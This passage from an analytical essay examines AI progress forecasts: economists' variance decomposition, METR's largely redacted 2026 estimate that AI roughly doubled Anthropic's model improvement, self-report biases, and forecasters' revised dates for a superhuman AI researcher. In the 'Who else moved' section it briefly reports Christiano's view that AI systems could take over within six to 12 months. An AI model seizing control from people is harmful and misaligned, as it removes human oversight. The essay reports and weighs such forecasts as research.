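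Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and pooled them. They then split the variance into individual uncertainty and disagreement, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's organisers had done, and also separated differences within a scenario from differences between scenarios. The results for economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 were:

| Source of variance | Share |
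|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. About 98% of the variance from disagreement concerns what the economy would do at a given level of AI progress. Forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 showed a similar pattern. Disagreement within scenarios made up 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur made up 0.2%.

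The last figure is so small because the economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% changes an economist's overall growth forecast by only roughly 0.13 points. Their forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

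The result therefore depends on these economists expecting modest effects. For people who expected rapid progress to add 20 percentage points to growth, the same difference in probability would change the forecast by 2.7 points, and disagreement about AI could easily matter most. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry. They also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, which limits the influence of anyone who expected explosive growth.

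The scenarios are also broad. "Rapid" covers AI that barely meets the description as well as AI far beyond it, so two economists who imagine different systems would appear to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues think this matters little because participants' written explanations showed that they read the scenarios fairly consistently. The analysis also merges slow and moderate progress, although economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, since their median growth forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. Other weaknesses are harder to assess. The researchers discarded 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, because the fitted distributions were inconsistent. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past growth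 rates.

The finding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability and effect are separate questions. Similarly, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026 but made much the same economic forecasts. However, the finding doesn't describe Narayanan and Kapoor's own dispute with *AI 2027* very well. Both sides accept that strong AGI within ten years would transform the world, but they disagree about whether anyone will build it by then, which is closer to Cunningham's account. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take longer partly because they think AI has to learn from real-world use, so in their view the speed of adoption also affects when AGI arrives.

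### What each side has said about 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still forecast a transformation lasting decades, according to Platformer's *AI as Normal Technology, revisited*, and Narayanan repeated this in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. But they now pay much more attention to recursive self-improvement, which in 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the normal technology framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the historical pattern, though he wasn't very worried about that.

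In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe an early test. They gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data, and in one attempt they stopped with more than half the budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the study, and they want to include people who disagree with them in future studies.

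A test by Epoch AI had a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers had achieved. This result makes it less likely that the reviewers' preferences explain the rejections, but it is also early and based on a single technique.

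Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The first question on its list is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still think the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities.

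In November 2025, the *AI 2027* group agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* group has moved further since then, and by November 2026 its forecast dates were so much earlier that at least some members no longer seem to hold that view.

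## The November 2026 evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project moved its dates in November 2026 mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an eleven-week investigation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures that autumn showing much less acceleration.

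### What METR measured

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the small news blog Bot Mutiny. They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try them, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

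Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it would not have been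 surprised by 1.3 or 3. Some team members disagreed with the majority.

The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Bot Mutiny reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Both figures could be right if, for example, the industry gains 14 points a year and one company used to gain 10 and now gains 19. The company's pace would be 1.9 times what it was, but only about 1.4 times the industry's. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger.

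METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. One of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to

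1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times its old level. If AI accounted for only 40% of the increase, the figure would be about 1.4.

AI contributed mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs that this might change. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly hold back progress over the next year, but it wasn't very confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times as more data arrived.

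### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version omits METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, its details of possible bottlenecks, and several of the measures that link Anthropic's use of AI to its results.

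Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but other forecasters still have to decide how far to trust METR.

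There are good reasons to trust the result. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and according to Zvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But METR depends on companies for access, and it noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. A sceptic might think that evidence of very fast progress helped both the share sale and the call for a slowdown.

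An earlier episode shows how a company's choice of what to publish can affect outsiders' estimates of the speedup. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later read the private version of the same document. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that it called a figure above two plausible. From one of Anthropic's indicators, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have pictured a much smaller number. METR also concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

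### Why self-reports persuade few people

Much of the evidence available to outsiders is what staff say about their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

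METR had reason to be careful. In a trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

The trial is strong evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, but weaker evidence about how large the error was at Anthropic in late 2026. The programmers thought their tasks had taken 0.8 times as long as they would have without AI, when the true figure was 1.19, so they overrated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. The same proportional error would reduce a twelvefold speedup to eightfold, which would still be very large. Nobody knows whether the error grows as the tools improve.

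METR tried to measure the effect again with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. This study produced the uplift estimate of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR (2026) warned could be far too low for the programmers and tasks missing from it. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that some programmers had come to rely on AI so much that they refused to work without it. Those who did take part no longer worked in a way that a simple timer could measure. The people who gain most from AI are therefore the hardest to compare with a control group. METR began redesigning the study.

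Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not measure how fast a company's models are improving. A programmer may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days, then wait as long as before for it to run. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be about 1.85 times as fast. So the employees' twelvefold estimate and METR's twofold one could both be right, though the one-half share is only illustrative.

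### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in August events had seemed to be behind it. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large in November.

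To update the model, the group kept its structure and its ranges of possible values, and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's figure. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of simulated futures had a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. Among the futures that matched, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The group's simpler methods gave later dates.

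| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only futures that match METR's figure | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

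Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In most of the futures that passed the filter, AI already had a lot of it. In the median future, AI's research taste matched an average researcher's by September 2026, a higher starting point than the simple extrapolation used.

The full model also allows AI to speed up its own improvement, while the simple extrapolation of research taste assumes that the recent pace continues. For example, work that would take 12 months at today's pace would take about seven and a half months if the pace doubled every six months.

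The group also estimated that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, and filtering on that figure too made the forecast later. In a typical future that reached 1.7 in November, the speedup had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies, so matching both figures selects futures with slower growth and later dates.

The February date comes from a model under which the observed acceleration was very unlikely. The model may therefore be wrong, and the filter cannot correct for that. The group tried to find out why the model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods are less exposed to this problem because they don't need the full model, and their results still mostly point to 2027.

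The measurement could be wrong instead. For METR's report to raise the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 from 4% (odds of 1 to 24) to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speedup was that large as if it was smaller. It is hard to put that much weight on a rough estimate whose supporting evidence is mostly secret. But the group did not rely on the report alone, and a somewhat smaller speedup could also justify moving the dates earlier.

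### Who else moved

Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors global risks, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual transition in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, gave three days of talks after the report. According to Zvi, he predicted very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

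Zvi changed his own forecast only a little. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He complained that the others should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

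| Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Not much different | Under 50% in 2027 |

Zvi's criticism is fair to anyone who believed the 1.5 figure but didn't think through what it implied, and less fair to anyone who discounted the figure because it came from the company selling the model. For the second group, confirmation by outsiders who had seen the data was new evidence, so a large update was reasonable. However, METR was studying Anthropic's data, so the two estimates could share the same errors.

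### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind found

OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November, less than two weeks after METR's. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the leading models since late 2024. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives both rates.

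Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months if the index rises 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4 points. A forecaster who already assumed a doubling time of about four months would have little reason to change their forecast.

The comparison with Anthropic is rough because Epoch AI's baseline starts in late 2024, while METR's starts in March 2024 and covers only Anthropic. If the industry was already speeding up by late 2024, OpenAI's comparison would miss part of the acceleration. But METR's baseline may also explain why Anthropic's figure is so high, since METR found a speedup of only 1.4 when it included other developers.

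The time OpenAI's agents worked for each researcher had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone willing to give up 40% of the team must think agents multiply its output by about 1.7 (1 / 0.6). This is far less than Anthropic's twelvefold estimate, perhaps because people think harder about the work AI can't do when they are asked about giving up colleagues.

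The researchers still credited people with most of the important ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent. OpenAI had cautioned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as its measures of coding and experiments suggested, because research has many other bottlenecks. It still considered the speedup from its agents meaningful.

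Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speedup in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

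Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing a change since October, but the two statements could also both be true of the same period. If new ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its old pace, and AI may be supplying that effort. For a similar reason, METR had thought beforehand that a large acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising.

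### The sceptics' replies

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, leaving open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute only partly resolves this, because a company can hire more researchers and run more experiments without spending more on its final training runs. METR had access to headcount and other data that could help separate these causes, but readers can't check how it used them.

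Naam thinks benchmarks overstate how well AI does real research tasks. He also argues that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He thinks it is irresponsible for a company to announce that its progress is about to double in speed while withholding the evidence. His own estimates use data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had released nothing as detailed.

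METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal and check the answer. It was unsure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving at open-ended work. It also gave reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. The sceptics therefore have good reason to doubt that the estimate implies a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, but they have not refuted the estimate itself.

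### How far the forecasters converged

The forecasts within the AI Futures Project did converge. Lifland's date moved about three years and Kokotajlo's moved less, because Lifland's had been later, and both now expect the milestone in the same year. The group had published its forecasts before the report appeared, so everyone could see that METR's figure had surprised them. This is much stronger evidence of a real change of mind than if they had only said afterwards that the news was important.

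The people who changed their views should not be counted as independent judges, because most were reacting to one report about one company. Several of the AI Futures Project's methods also used Anthropic's data. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the same record of automated tasks to get nearly full automation by the end of 2027, so his result adds little independent confirmation. The forecasters also belong to a small community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

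Their dates also depend on two shared assumptions, that progress on benchmarks will carry over to research taste and that AI can improve AI without meeting a new bottleneck. One of the group's methods, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assumes the second. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. Someone who rejects either assumption can accept every number in METR's report and still forecast a much later date. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended work.

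The largest groups of forecasters have not yet published a response. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel last gave its AGI dates in the spring, and the AI researchers whose survey came out in September answered it in December 2024. If the panel's experts also move their dates much earlier, the report will have persuaded people well outside the community that produced it. Otherwise, their dates will be further from the AI Futures Project's than they were before METR went to Anthropic.

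More evidence should arrive soon. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. The AI Futures Project's forecasts can also be checked before long, because half of the futures that matched METR's figure contain a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.
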